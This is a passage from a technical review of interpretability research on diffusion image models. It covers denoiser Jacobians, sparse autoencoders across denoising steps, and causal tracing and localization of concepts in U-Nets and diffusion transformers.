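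Between the lines, the step changes the first line's weight from 0.5 to 0.18, so the denoiser switches from an even mixture to mostly the second line. The Jacobian contains terms proportional to $w_1 w_2$, which is largest when the weights are equal. Farther out along one line, that line's weight stays close to 1, so the denoiser is nearly a fixed projection multiplied by 0.71. The errors also depend on the direction of the step. If the first coordinate rises by 1 instead, they are 9% and 16%.

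The second row also shows the weakness of the linearity measure. The cosine similarity between the predicted and actual outputs is 0.94, even though the predicted change is off by 75%.

The example also shows why local linearity doesn't imply a shared direction. Raising the first coordinate by 1 changes the output by 0.87 at $(2, 0.5, 0)$ but by only 0.05 at $(0.5, 3, 0)$, where the second line dominates. Both points lie in fairly linear regions, but with different Jacobians.

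At very high noise, the exponents approach zero and every subspace gets the same weight regardless of the image, so the ideal denoiser applies one matrix to every input. This could help explain why Park and colleagues found that subspaces were most similar at pure noise, although they measured derivatives in h-space. At low noise, the weights are nearly 0 or 1, so the denoiser is close to linear within each region but changes abruptly at the boundaries between regions.

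Real images fit this model only roughly. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fitted a mixture of low-rank Gaussians to four image datasets and compared the images it generated with those a U-Net generated from the same starting noise. The mixture reproduced coarse structure but lost fine detail. For simple pictures of clothing, its average distance from the U-Net's output was 57.6, compared with 72.6 for a single Gaussian. For photographs of faces, the two distances were 35.8 and 36.8.

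The number of dimensions is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimated between 11 and 17 for four sets of photographs, whereas *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) cites estimates of a few hundred for images in a compressed space of tens of thousands of dimensions. The theorem also doesn't account for the nearly full rank that Chen and colleagues measured close to pure noise.

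### The same geometry in the score

Saito and Matsubara criticise methods based on middle layers because skip connections carry information around those layers. They define a pullback metric through the score $s(x_t)$ instead. The posterior mean and the score are related by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0 = x_t + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,s(x_t)$, so their Jacobians satisfy

$$J_{\hat x_0} = \frac{I + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,J_s}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

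When the data lie on a single line and $\bar\alpha_t = 0.5$, the derivative of the score is $-1$ along the line and $-2$ across it. The derivative of the posterior mean is 0.71 along the line and 0 across it. The directions that keep an image realistic are therefore those in which the score changes least and the posterior mean changes most.

Saito and Matsubara interpolate between two images by searching for the path along which the score changes least in total. They report more natural transitions than with existing methods. Because the score's Jacobian varies from place to place, the best path is generally curved, though each short piece is almost straight.

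### Editing one region of an image

Chen and colleagues turned their findings into an editing method called LOCO Edit, which changes one region of a picture and keeps the rest:

1. Use DDIM inversion to take the photograph to a noise level between $t = 0.5$ and $t = 0.7$, where the Jacobian has low rank.
2. Mark the region to edit, such as the eyes, and compute the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian for that region alone. Choose one of them, $v$.
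3. Compute the leading five input directions $\bar V$ for everything outside the region, and remove them from $v$:

$$v_p = (I - \bar V \bar V^\top)\,v.$$

4. Add $\lambda v_p$ to the noisy image once and denoise as usual.

The low rank makes step 3 practical, because a few directions account for most of what could change outside the region. Larger values of $\lambda$ gave stronger edits and negative values reversed them, for example making eyes larger or smaller. Chen and colleagues showed this in pictures for $\lambda$ from $-15$ to 15, but did not measure whether the effect was proportional to $\lambda$.

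They also applied directions found in one image to other images. Human raters judged 91% of these transfers successful, compared with 58% for Asyrp, the method of Kwon and colleagues, and 14% for the earlier Jacobian directions of Park and colleagues. An edit counted as successful only if it also left unrelated regions unchanged, which favours a method that uses a mask. The low score for the Jacobian directions may partly reflect edits that changed too much of the image.

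Chen and colleagues attribute the transfer to linearity and argue that the direction doesn't depend on the image, but they compute it from a Jacobian that depends on the image. Their theorem implies only that, near pure noise, the leading directions of all images span the same subspace. The individual directions could still differ between images.

The training data may explain much of why the edits transferred between images. Most of the images had a centred face, animal or flower, and the direction for editing eyes was a pattern shaped like eyes. Edits still transferred between datasets and between images with moderate differences in position, but they did almost nothing when the target image lacked the relevant feature.

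### Why features are easiest to read at intermediate noise

Linear probes for an image's class usually work best on activations from moderately noisy images, better than on those from clean ones. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, explain this by adding fine detail to the mixture of subspaces. In their model, an image has a strong component in the subspace for its class and a weaker one, of relative size $\delta$, in the other classes' subspaces. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the class is certain, the ideal denoiser multiplies the two components by

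$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}.$$

For $\delta = 0.2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, these factors are 0.99 and 0.80, so the denoiser keeps nearly everything. At $\sigma = 0.5$ they are 0.80 and 0.14, so denoising at moderate noise removes most of the detail irrelevant to the class. With still more noise, the denoiser can no longer identify which subspace the image came from.

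Li and colleagues measured feature quality as the ratio of class-related to other content, and derived the approximation

$$\text{SNR} \approx \frac{C_t}{K-1}\left(\frac{1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,g(w^+)}{1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}\,g(w^-)}\right)^2, \qquad g(w) = (1-\delta^2)\,w + \delta^2.$$

Here $w^+$ is the average weight on the correct class, $w^-$ is the average weight on each wrong class, and $C_t$ is a factor that falls slowly with noise. The fraction in brackets is close to 1 at very low noise, because $\sigma^2/\delta^2$ is small, and at very high noise, because $w^+$ and $w^-$ are nearly equal. At intermediate noise levels it can be much larger. The square of the fraction is about 34 when $\delta = 0.2$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and confidence in the correct class is complete.

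As noise increased, the accuracy of linear probes on two sets of natural images rose and then fell, as the measured ratio did. Performance in segmentation, which assigns a class to each pixel, also peaked at intermediate noise. This pattern may not hold for every feature. The depth probes of Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg had their lowest error at the last of 15 steps, and fine detail that doesn't matter for an object's class may well help with depth.

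The peak also depended on whether the model had learned to generalize. When Li and colleagues trained U-Nets on fewer images, the peak faded until accuracy simply fell as noise increased. In a model trained on 4,096 images, the peak was clear until about 7.5 million training iterations, then gradually disappeared as the model began to reproduce its training images. The best noise level for probing may therefore differ in an overtrained version of the same network.

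### Steering and memorized images

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, studied how memorization affects the activations themselves. They analysed a small denoiser with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = W_2\,h(x), \qquad h(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_1^\top x).$$

If the network has at least as many hidden neurons as training images, and those images are different enough from one another, one solution stores a scaled copy of each image in the weights of a separate neuron. A noisy version of a stored image then activates almost only that image's neuron. With many images per cluster and relatively few neurons, the weights instead capture the main ways the images in a cluster vary, and each image activates several neurons. If some images appear many times in the data, the network can memorize those and generalize on the rest.

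In three larger models (Stable Diffusion 1.4, a diffusion transformer, and a U-Net trained on small images), memorized images also produced a few very large activations, while new images produced more even ones. The standard deviation of the activations was enough to distinguish the two groups almost perfectly. It was higher for the memorized image in 98.7% to 99.8% of random pairs of one memorized and one new image. For two of the models, Zhang and colleagues had left out images of intermediate similarity to the training data, which made the groups easier to distinguish.

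They then steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a single vector per style, which they computed by generating 100 images in that style and averaging the activations over images and positions. They added this vector in the second half of the U-Net during the last 20 of 40 steps. As the strength increased, generalized images took on the style gradually, while memorized images hardly changed at first and then changed abruptly, which made fine control difficult. They compared example images and did not count how often each pattern occurred.

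The small network explains only part of this. Its output is linear in $h$, so adding $a v$ to the activations would shift the output by $a W_2 v$ whether or not the image is memorized. The threshold must come from something the small network lacks, such as further nonlinear layers or repeated denoising. Repeated denoising is plausible because near a memorized image the Jacobian has extremely low rank and is dominated by the stored image. Later steps could therefore remove a small shift and restore the stored image, but fail to remove a large one.

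### Shared vectors in language models

The evidence that one vector can work for many inputs is stronger for language models than for diffusion models. Nanda and colleagues used fixed probe directions to flip discs almost without error across many Othello positions, whereas most claims about transfer in diffusion models rely on raters' judgments or selected pictures. But Othello is a narrow domain, so this result is perhaps more comparable to those on aligned faces than to those on ImageNet.

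For ordinary text, the closest counterpart to the Jacobian experiments is a method that averages Jacobians over a few subjects of a relation. Hernandez and colleagues introduced it in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), and Merullo and colleagues later used it to study the effect of pretraining data. For many relations, though not all, the average also worked well on other subjects, so the Jacobians for those relations differ less between subjects than they seem to between images late in denoising. Even then, the subjects share only a matrix, and the change needed to turn one answer into another can still depend on the relation and the answers.

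Repetition in the training data seems to have opposite effects in the two sets of experiments. In language models, relations became more linear when their subject-object pairs appeared together more often. In diffusion models, duplicated images are the most likely to be memorized, and so the hardest to steer. The two results are compatible because a frequently repeated relation still includes many different subjects that can share one map, whereas copies of a single image give the network no variation to generalize from.

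## Sparse autoencoders applied across denoising steps, 2024 to 2026

Jacobian methods find directions one image at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder, which researchers had already used on language models, learns thousands of candidate directions from many images at once. In a diffusion model, it can also help test whether directions stay the same across denoising steps, because a researcher can train a single autoencoder on all the steps and see how well it fits.

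### From text tokens to image patches

At each layer, an autoencoder receives one activation per token from a left-to-right language model, but one per patch at every denoising step from a diffusion model. With a 16-by-16 grid of patches and 50 steps, a single layer produces 12,800 activations for one image. Many are nearly redundant because neighbouring patches and successive steps have similar activations. The typical size and content of the activations also change as the noise decreases.

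Most of the studies use a top-k autoencoder, which limits how many entries in the list of feature strengths, $z$, can be nonzero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(a - b) + c)\big), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b.$$

Here $b$ and $c$ are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero, so the loss needs no penalty for using many features. The columns of $W_d$ form the dictionary, and each column is a candidate concept direction. The usual measure of fit is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

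### A dictionary from a single step

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, studied SDXL Turbo, a U-Net that can generate an image in one denoising step. They chose four of its 11 cross-attention blocks and fitted a separate autoencoder to each block's update, meaning its output minus its input. They trained each autoencoder on 384 million vectors from 1.5 million prompts. The best autoencoders had 5,120 features, with 160 active at a time.

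These dictionaries also worked on SDXL Turbo's four-step process and on the 20-step process of SDXL, its parent model. Explained variance stayed high throughout, and consecutive steps used very similar features. But comparing only consecutive steps can miss a gradual change that leaves the first and last steps with few features in common.

To test whether the features affect the image, Surkov and colleagues generated two pictures from the same noise with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". They marked the object in both pictures, moved some of its features from one run to the other, and measured how well the result matched the new prompt and how much the picture had changed. For a given amount of change, sparse features gave a better match than individual neurons in every kind of edit except deleting an object, or eight of the nine tested.

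Transferring sparse autoencoder features also beat a simple baseline that transferred the whole activation, again except for deletions. But Surkov and colleagues call this baseline "highly effective", and the two methods' results converged as they transferred more features. The dictionary's main advantage is that it allows smaller, more selective edits.

The selected features came mostly from the second half of the U-Net. Most of the features for colour, material, background and style came from one block there, and most of the features for other edits came from the block before it. The narrow middle of the U-Net had little effect, although Kwon and colleagues had found it the easiest place to edit in their face models.

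With classifier-free guidance, the effect of a feature depends on how it is applied in the runs with and without the prompt. Suppose adding a feature shifts the noise prediction by $\delta$ in each run. With guidance strength $w$, adding it in both runs shifts the combined prediction by only $\delta$. Surkov and colleagues instead added the feature in the run with the prompt and subtracted it in the other, which shifts the combined prediction by $(2w-1)\delta$, or $14\delta$ when $w = 7.5$.

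### Classes across layers and architectures

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) compared U-Nets with a diffusion transformer. They gave the models photographs with an empty prompt, averaged each layer's activations over the image, and trained autoencoders with 32 active features. For each feature, they took the ten images that activated it most and computed the standard deviation of their class labels. A lower value means the images belong to fewer classes.

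In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the narrow middle of the network had the lowest value for broad categories such as ships and elephants (9.35, compared with 25.61 for a late layer). For breeds of cats and dogs, a layer in the second half had the lowest value (8.59, compared with 9.48 in the middle). In the transformer, a block about halfway through had the lowest value for breeds.

The average feature was barely more specific to breed than chance, if the dataset's 37 breeds are labelled 0 to 36. The labels of ten random pictures would then have a standard deviation of about 10, and the measured values ranged from 8.59 to 10.18. The measure also depends on how the classes happen to be numbered.

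The classifiers that Kim and colleagues trained directly on the activations provide more convincing evidence. They identified 88.6% of the breeds from both the U-Net's second half and the transformer's middle block, but only 70.0% from the U-Net's narrow middle. Breed information is therefore available without a narrow layer. The study did not change the activations during generation to test whether the models use this information.

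### When composition and style become fixed

In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) studied the order in which concepts settle. They trained separate autoencoders for three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 at the first, middle and last of 50 denoising steps. They labelled a feature "dog", for example, if the area where it was active overlapped enough with the dogs a segmentation model found in the finished images.

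From these labels they predicted where each object in the prompt would appear. At the first step, the predicted and actual areas had an average overlap (intersection over union) of about 0.26, even though the model's estimate of the clean image still showed nothing recognisable. Such early prediction is possible because, with DDIM, the prompt and the starting noise determine the final image. The match is rough, and guessing that every object is in the centre would also score above zero. The predictions improved until about the middle of the process and then levelled off.

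Tinaz and colleagues then changed features in the narrow middle layer at different stages of denoising, which starts from pure noise at $t = 1$. In some experiments they tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture, and in others they added a feature for a style, such as cartoons, to the whole picture.

| Period | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early ($t$ from 1 to 0.6) | The object appears in the chosen quarter | The composition changes, but the style does not appear |
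| Middle ($t$ from 0.6 to 0.2) | The layout stays, with some distortion | The style changes and the layout stays |
| Late ($t$ from 0.2 to 0) | Only small details change | Only small textures change |

In one edit during the middle period of denoising, adding "book" to a corner of the image turned a teacup there into a book but did not move the large book. This layout result agrees with the work of Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, who could move objects only in the first few steps.

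The evidence on style is less clear. Tinaz and colleagues used a separate dictionary for each period and matched style features between dictionaries by the similarity of their verbal labels. The early edit may have failed because style can't be changed that early, or because the early feature didn't represent the same thing as the later one. Testing the same direction in every period would help distinguish these explanations.

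### Good reconstructions from very few features

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to FLUX.1 Schnell, a transformer with 12 billion parameters. They worked mostly on a layer about halfway through the model and trained the autoencoders mainly on images generated in one step from pure noise.

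Shabalin and colleagues' first dictionaries explained over 60% of the variance, yet more than 99% of the features were dead, meaning they were hardly ever active. A few dozen directions contained most of the variance, a concentration they consider unusual for a language model. An autoencoder could therefore lower its error by reconstructing only those directions. When they rescaled the activations so that every principal direction had equal variance, fewer than 30% of the features were dead.

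The features in a dictionary of 64,000, with 64 active at a time, were generally easier for a vision-language model to describe than the network's neurons, although a few neurons scored extremely well. Adding a feature's direction often had the expected effect, but only with a suitable prompt. For example, adding an anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suggest that features may work only within a local region of related images, which would resemble the local linearity in the Jacobian experiments.

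Dead features also occur outside FLUX. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders with 18,432 features each on two transformers that generate images in one step, varying the layer, the type of autoencoder and how the activations were prepared. One autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.9997 while using only 1.5% of its features, or about 280. Starting the offset $b$ at the mean or median activation instead of zero increased the share of features in use in every comparison. How the activations are prepared can therefore determine which concepts appear in a dictionary, even when the reconstruction is nearly perfect either way.

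### TIDE and the effect of adding the timestep

The studies so far trained either at one step or separately at several. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, trained one autoencoder per layer on activations from all noise levels of PixArt, a diffusion transformer with 28 layers. Before the activation $x$ reaches the dictionary, a small network adjusts it according to the timestep $t$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \cdot (1 + \mathrm{scale}(t)) + \mathrm{shift}(t).$$

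This imitates how the transformer uses the timestep to rescale its activations, and the small network starts from the transformer's weights for that operation. The dictionary that follows is the same at every step. Huang and colleagues also tested training on a random sixteenth of the patches from each image, which avoids many near-duplicates. The table shows results on 500 held-out images, averaged over all layers.

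| Autoencoder | Squared error | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain, with patch sampling | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| With timestep | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| With timestep and patch sampling | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

When patch sampling was already in use, adding the timestep reduced the squared error by 19%, from 1.26e-2 to 1.02e-2, but raised the cosine similarity only from 0.962 to 0.964. Cosine similarity depends only on the direction of the reconstruction, while squared error also depends on its length. If every reconstruction had the best possible length, its squared error relative to the activation's squared length would be $1 - \cos^2$, and the increase in cosine similarity would lower the error by only about 5%. Most of the improvement probably comes from more accurate lengths, or from a few large activations that dominate the average error.

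One fixed dictionary can therefore match the directions of activations at all noise levels about as well as one that receives the timestep. This doesn't show that each concept keeps the same direction across noise levels, because a dictionary with 73,728 features could use one feature for dogs at high noise and a different one at low noise, and still fit the activations equally well on average.

The dictionary is also less sparse than Huang and colleagues' figure of 5% active features suggests. If that means 5% of the whole dictionary, nearly 3,700 features are active at once in a space of 4,608 dimensions. That many random directions would span 80% of the dimensions.

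They also generated images with the reconstructions in place of the original activations and scored the images by Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are more like real ones. The distance rose from 7.30 to 7.45 when the autoencoder received the timestep and to 7.93 when it did not. In the second-to-last block, however, the autoencoder without the timestep did better, with 7.34 compared with 7.64. Replacing activations in the fourth block raised the distance to 10.49, so the reconstruction there left out information that later layers use.

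The timestep seems to matter more in FLUX.1 Schnell. *DifFRACT* (2026) describes transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict the output of a block's small per-patch network from its input. Without the timestep, the transcoders for the prompt vectors had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. The two results come from different models and tasks, so neither shows how much dictionaries in general depend on the timestep.

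### Which features carry a concept over time

Tracking individual features gives more direct evidence than measuring the average fit. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) trained a single dictionary of 10,240 features on activations from four blocks of SDXL and all 50 denoising steps. A small adapter for each block adjusts the activations before they reach the dictionary, and another component adds a timestep-dependent offset.

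For each of eight kinds of object, the ten features that best distinguished prompts with the object from prompts without it were selected twice, using a different range of steps each time. The overlap between the two sets, measured as the number of features in both divided by the number in either, was 0.735 with the timestep component and 0.720 without it. Both figures correspond to more than eight shared features out of ten.

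A step-by-step comparison showed more change. In the earliest of the four blocks, the average overlap between a concept's top five features at the start and its top five at later steps fell from 0.746 to 0.485, and overlap fell in the other blocks too. For trains and horses, some features in the first half of the U-Net were active early and then faded, while some in the second half became active later. A fixed dictionary therefore covers the whole process, but some of the features that represent a concept are replaced during denoising.

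Lei and Yao also used the dictionary to remove concepts. On 142 prompts from a nudity benchmark, a detector flagged 59 images before the removal and 1 after. Removing a green truck left green in the background, so the object and its colour had partly separate features. One feature responded to cats, dogs and horses, and removing it could affect all three.

Lei and Yao subtracted 5 times a feature's current contribution for nudity and 10 times for other concepts, with a cap on the total change. Subtracting the contribution once would have removed it. As with the Golden Gate Bridge feature, such strong edits are weaker evidence about how features act at ordinary strengths.

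*Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of an activation carries over from earlier steps. The activations came from the narrow middle layer of Stable Diffusion 1.5, recorded at six points about ten steps apart. Predicting that the normalised activation would stay the same from one point to the next explained 57% of the variance at the later point, and a fitted linear map explained 67%. After the first 10 to 15 steps, the activations differed mainly in scale, which fits the suggestion that TIDE's timestep input mostly corrects the activations' lengths.

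They then trained an autoencoder on the part that the linear map could not predict,

$$r_i = a_i - (W_i a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

together with the first activation. Each feature spans all six points. If a feature adds the vector $u_i$ at point $i$, its direction there is

$$\phi_i = W_i\,\phi_{i-1} + u_i.$$

A feature can therefore appear at one denoising step and persist while its direction changes as the linear map predicts. Such a feature is less stable than one with a fixed direction, but a researcher could still use the map to convert its direction from one step to another.

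For comparison, Yeung and colleagues trained an autoencoder of the same size directly on the six activations. It reconstructed the activations better than the autoencoder trained on changes (58% of the variance versus 47%) but the unpredictable changes worse (18% versus 31%). In the autoencoder trained on changes, 64% of the features were active mainly at a single transition, compared with 4% in the one trained on activations.

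They tested whether this timing was real by switching the prompt partway through generation, for example from "cat" to "tiger". Using the five features that changed most, they picked the correct time out of four in 60% of cases. Using the comparison autoencoder, they were right in 25% of cases, the same as chance.

A similar test on a diffusion transformer changed the image class at one of three times. A classifier using the five most informative features was 62% accurate, compared with 54% for a TIDE-style dictionary. Removing information about the overall size of the change eliminated this advantage, but the advantage remained in a version that used all the features.

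Fixed vectors can still work for editing even if the features that represent a concept change across denoising steps. Xu and colleagues applied a dictionary from a one-step transformer to that transformer's multi-step teacher model. They chose one feature to match a phrase such as "red dress" and added its direction to the object's activations at every step, scaled to the usual size of the activations at that step. Averaged over 15 dictionaries, the edit achieved 82% of the improvement from a reference direction, computed from the difference between the original image's activations and those of an image that already had the desired property.

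The figure was 79% in the one-step model, so the directions worked at least as well by this measure when applied over many steps. But the edits changed the rest of the picture more, with a perceptual distance of about 0.24 compared with 0.16. Xu and colleagues chose the best strength for each image, which makes the edits look more reliable than they would be with one fixed strength.

### What a good dictionary proves

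Huang and colleagues found features for depth, kinds of object and parts such as beaks, and took them as confirmation that the model had organised these concepts in training. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. A good reconstruction shows that a sparse linear code fits the activations, and a nameable feature shows that one entry in the code tracks something people recognise. In Lee and colleagues' terms, both results concern whether a representation has formed. The edits also show that a direction affects the image, but not that the network computes with that feature as a unit, since many other directions could have similar effects.

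Yeung and colleagues built two autoencoders of the same size and sparsity from the same activations. The two described different things because one minimised the error in the activations and the other minimised the error in the unpredictable changes. A researcher can't tell from the quality of the fit which of them, if either, matches the steps of the network's computation.

One control is to train the same autoencoder on a network with random weights. If its features are just as easy to name, the names may reflect patterns in the data that even an untrained network preserves. Heap and colleagues ran this test on language models in 2025 and found features about as interpretable as those from trained models. Shabalin and colleagues cite that work and note that their own automatic descriptions may rely on simple properties such as colour.

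The linear probes that Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg used in diffusion models passed a similar control. Autoencoders might still fail it, because an autoencoder only has to reproduce its input, not predict an outside label as a probe does.

Another control is to retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Xu and colleagues cite evidence from language models that autoencoders trained on the same data can learn different features. Their own comparison of 150 autoencoders used one training seed, and Yeung and colleagues trained one model of each kind. Lei and Yao varied the seed for the noise that starts each image, but kept the same autoencoder. The overlap of a concept's features fell to 0.525, which shows that the selected features depend on the images. The test does not show whether a second autoencoder would learn the same features.

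Researchers have compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods in both diffusion models and language models. According to Xu and colleagues, steering language models with sparse autoencoders did worse on the AxBench benchmark than prompting and other simple baselines. Later work improved the results by selecting features by their effect on the output rather than by the inputs that activate them. A third study found that autoencoders with better reconstruction and sparsity scores did not reliably perform better on practical tasks.

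The results for diffusion models are more mixed. Surkov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features worked better than neurons and whole activations in most kinds of edit. In the prompt-switching test, a classifier that used all the features identified the time in 45% of cases, but one that used the difference in activations, without an autoencoder, reached 53%.

Xu and colleagues also tried the simplest method, changing the prompt and generating the image again from the same noise. In all three models, this matched the requested change better than the best single feature did. But in the one-step model that supplied the dictionary for the teacher, it also changed the rest of the picture more than twice as much.

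## Locating and steering concepts as transformers replaced U-Nets, 2023 to 2026

The first editing directions were found in the narrow middle layer of U-Nets, a layer that newer transformer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX don't have. Findings that result from learning to remove noise should still hold in these models, but those that depended on the narrow layer should not. Comparing the two kinds of model doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because the newer models are also larger, use different text encoders and often generate an image in only a few steps.

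### Causal tracing in Stable Diffusion

Causal tracing is a method for finding which parts of a network carry a piece of information from input to output. Researchers developed it for language models, and Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted it to Stable Diffusion. For a prompt such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh", they compared three runs:

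1. In the clean run, the model generates the picture as usual.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the word vectors for "Van Gogh" makes the picture lose the style.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one, but with one layer's activations copied from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, that layer alone carries enough information to produce it. Basu and colleagues judged whether a concept had returned by the CLIP score, the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and the original caption. They tested objects, styles, colours and actions.

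Many of the U-Net's layers passed the test, especially in its second half, and which layers passed depended on the attribute. The first self-attention layer could restore only style, and a cross-attention layer in the narrow middle could restore only actions. Most cross-attention layers failed, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

The text encoder gave a much simpler result. For every attribute, the only layer that passed was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the subject ("Gogh" in this example). This suggested a quick way to edit the model. Let $W'$ be that layer's output matrix, $k_i$ the vector that enters it for "Van Gogh" in one caption, and $v_i$ the output that it gives for a neutral replacement such as "painting". The new matrix $W$ minimises

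$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2 .$$

The first term maps the artist's name to the neutral output, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution, so an edit takes less than a second. In one test, the researchers changed whom the model depicts as the US president. The images' CLIP score fell from 0.28 to 0.23 for the outdated name and rose from 0.22 to 0.29 for the correct one. The same kind of edit did not work at the encoder's other 11 self-attention layers.

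Results differed in language models, where Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to place factual knowledge in the middle layers of models such as GPT-J, in the small networks that process each token separately. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the tracing results barely predicted which of those layers would be best to edit. A layer can carry a fact to the output even when editing another layer's weights would change the answer more effectively. In Stable Diffusion's text encoder, tracing and editing identified the same location, but this evidence covers only one location in one encoder.

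### Locations differ between models

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) repeated the tracing on newer models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, and the earlier result held only in part. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still had a single decisive layer in its text encoder, but Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), which combines two CLIP encoders, and DeepFloyd, which uses the text-only encoder T5, did not. In the U-Nets, only about 5% of SDXL's layers passed the test, and DeepFloyd had no strong candidates.

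They therefore tested this more directly by giving a few adjacent cross-attention layers a different prompt from the rest, for example one that asks for "a painting" without naming Van Gogh. If the style disappears, it must enter the picture mainly through those layers. They searched windows of two to five layers for the one with the largest effect, and the table gives that window's first layer.

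| Model | Text encoder | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | One CLIP encoder | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL (70 cross-attention layers) | Two CLIP encoders | 45 | 15 | 45 |
| DeepFloyd | T5 | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt | Depends on the prompt |

Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from the normal and altered models, and confirmed the expected change in 93% of cases.

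Cross-attention layers matter in the prompt-swap test even though most of them failed the tracing test, because the two tests measure different things. Tracing measures whether a layer can restore the concept alone, which is difficult for one cross-attention layer while all the others still receive the corrupted prompt. The prompt swap identifies layers that the concept needs, and a concept may need several layers together even if none of them is enough by itself.

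OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on pictures from another generator, had the same concept locations as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Basu and colleagues suggest that locations depend more on the architecture than on the training data, but OpenJourney may have inherited its locations along with Stable Diffusion's weights. Locations did differ between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, which have similar U-Nets but different text encoders.

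In DeepFloyd, the best window started at layer 6 for "the British monarch" and at layer 12 for "the president of the United States", so even two facts of the same kind had different locations. Quick weight edits to the cross-attention layers failed in DeepFloyd, although they worked in the other models. The researchers attribute the failure to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. In CLIP, each token receives information only from earlier tokens, so the last token of a name collects most of what the encoder represents about it. In T5, information flows both ways, so tokens after the name also carry part of it, and an edit that changes only the name's last token misses that part. DeepFloyd is a U-Net, so the move to transformers did not cause the failure.

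Some concepts could be narrowed down further, to a small group of neurons within the layers that control them. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, setting 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons in those layers to zero removed an artist's style, but the pictures got worse as more neurons were set to zero. Those neurons probably serve other concepts as well.

### Which transformer blocks carry a concept

Some diffusion transformers, such as PixArt and SANA, still have separate cross-attention layers. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 use joint attention instead, in which prompt tokens and image patches attend to each other and the network updates both. A prompt vector in a late block may therefore contain information about the image as well as the text.

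Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, used a measure that works for both designs. For image patch $i$ and prompt token $j$, it is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_h \text{attn}^h_{i,j}\; v^h_j W^h_o \Big\rVert ,$$

where $\text{attn}^h_{i,j}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector and $W^h_o$ is the head's output matrix. The result is the length of the vector that the token adds to the patch. They averaged this over patches, prompts and random seeds, and ranked the blocks. To check the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert" in place of "the Batman walking through a desert".

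The study covered artistic styles, celebrities, landmarks, animals, copyrighted characters and unsafe content. The relevant blocks were tightly concentrated in SANA and more spread out in PixArt. In FLUX, swapping the prompt in just two of the 57 blocks noticeably weakened copyrighted characters, whereas animals depended on many more blocks. This may be because a famous character has a specific name and appearance, while the model can infer an animal from many clues, but this explanation wasn't tested.

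The number of blocks in which the prompt had to be changed also varied by artist. In PixArt, which has 28 blocks, changing it in four made about 80% of the artists' styles unrecognisable. Picasso's style usually required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12. Simple, abstract styles seemed to need fewer blocks than detailed ones, but the evidence is thin, since this pattern came from a language model that was given lists of artists' names.

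The ranking is useful but not optimal. Zarei and colleagues tried every window of six neighbouring blocks in PixArt, and the best window reduced the pictures' similarity to the artist's style by 0.081. The six blocks that their measure selected reduced it by 0.070, which is 86% of that effect, with a 28th of the work. The measure depends only on the length of the added vector, so it can favour a block that adds a lot to the patches but has little effect on the concept.

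Fine-tuning only five of PixArt's 28 blocks, chosen using the ranking, removed artists' styles about as well as fine-tuning the whole model and did less damage to other concepts. This is better evidence for a link between location and editing than the tracing results in language models. However, the comparison was only with fine-tuning all 28 blocks, so five other blocks might have worked as well.

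### Concept maps from attention outputs

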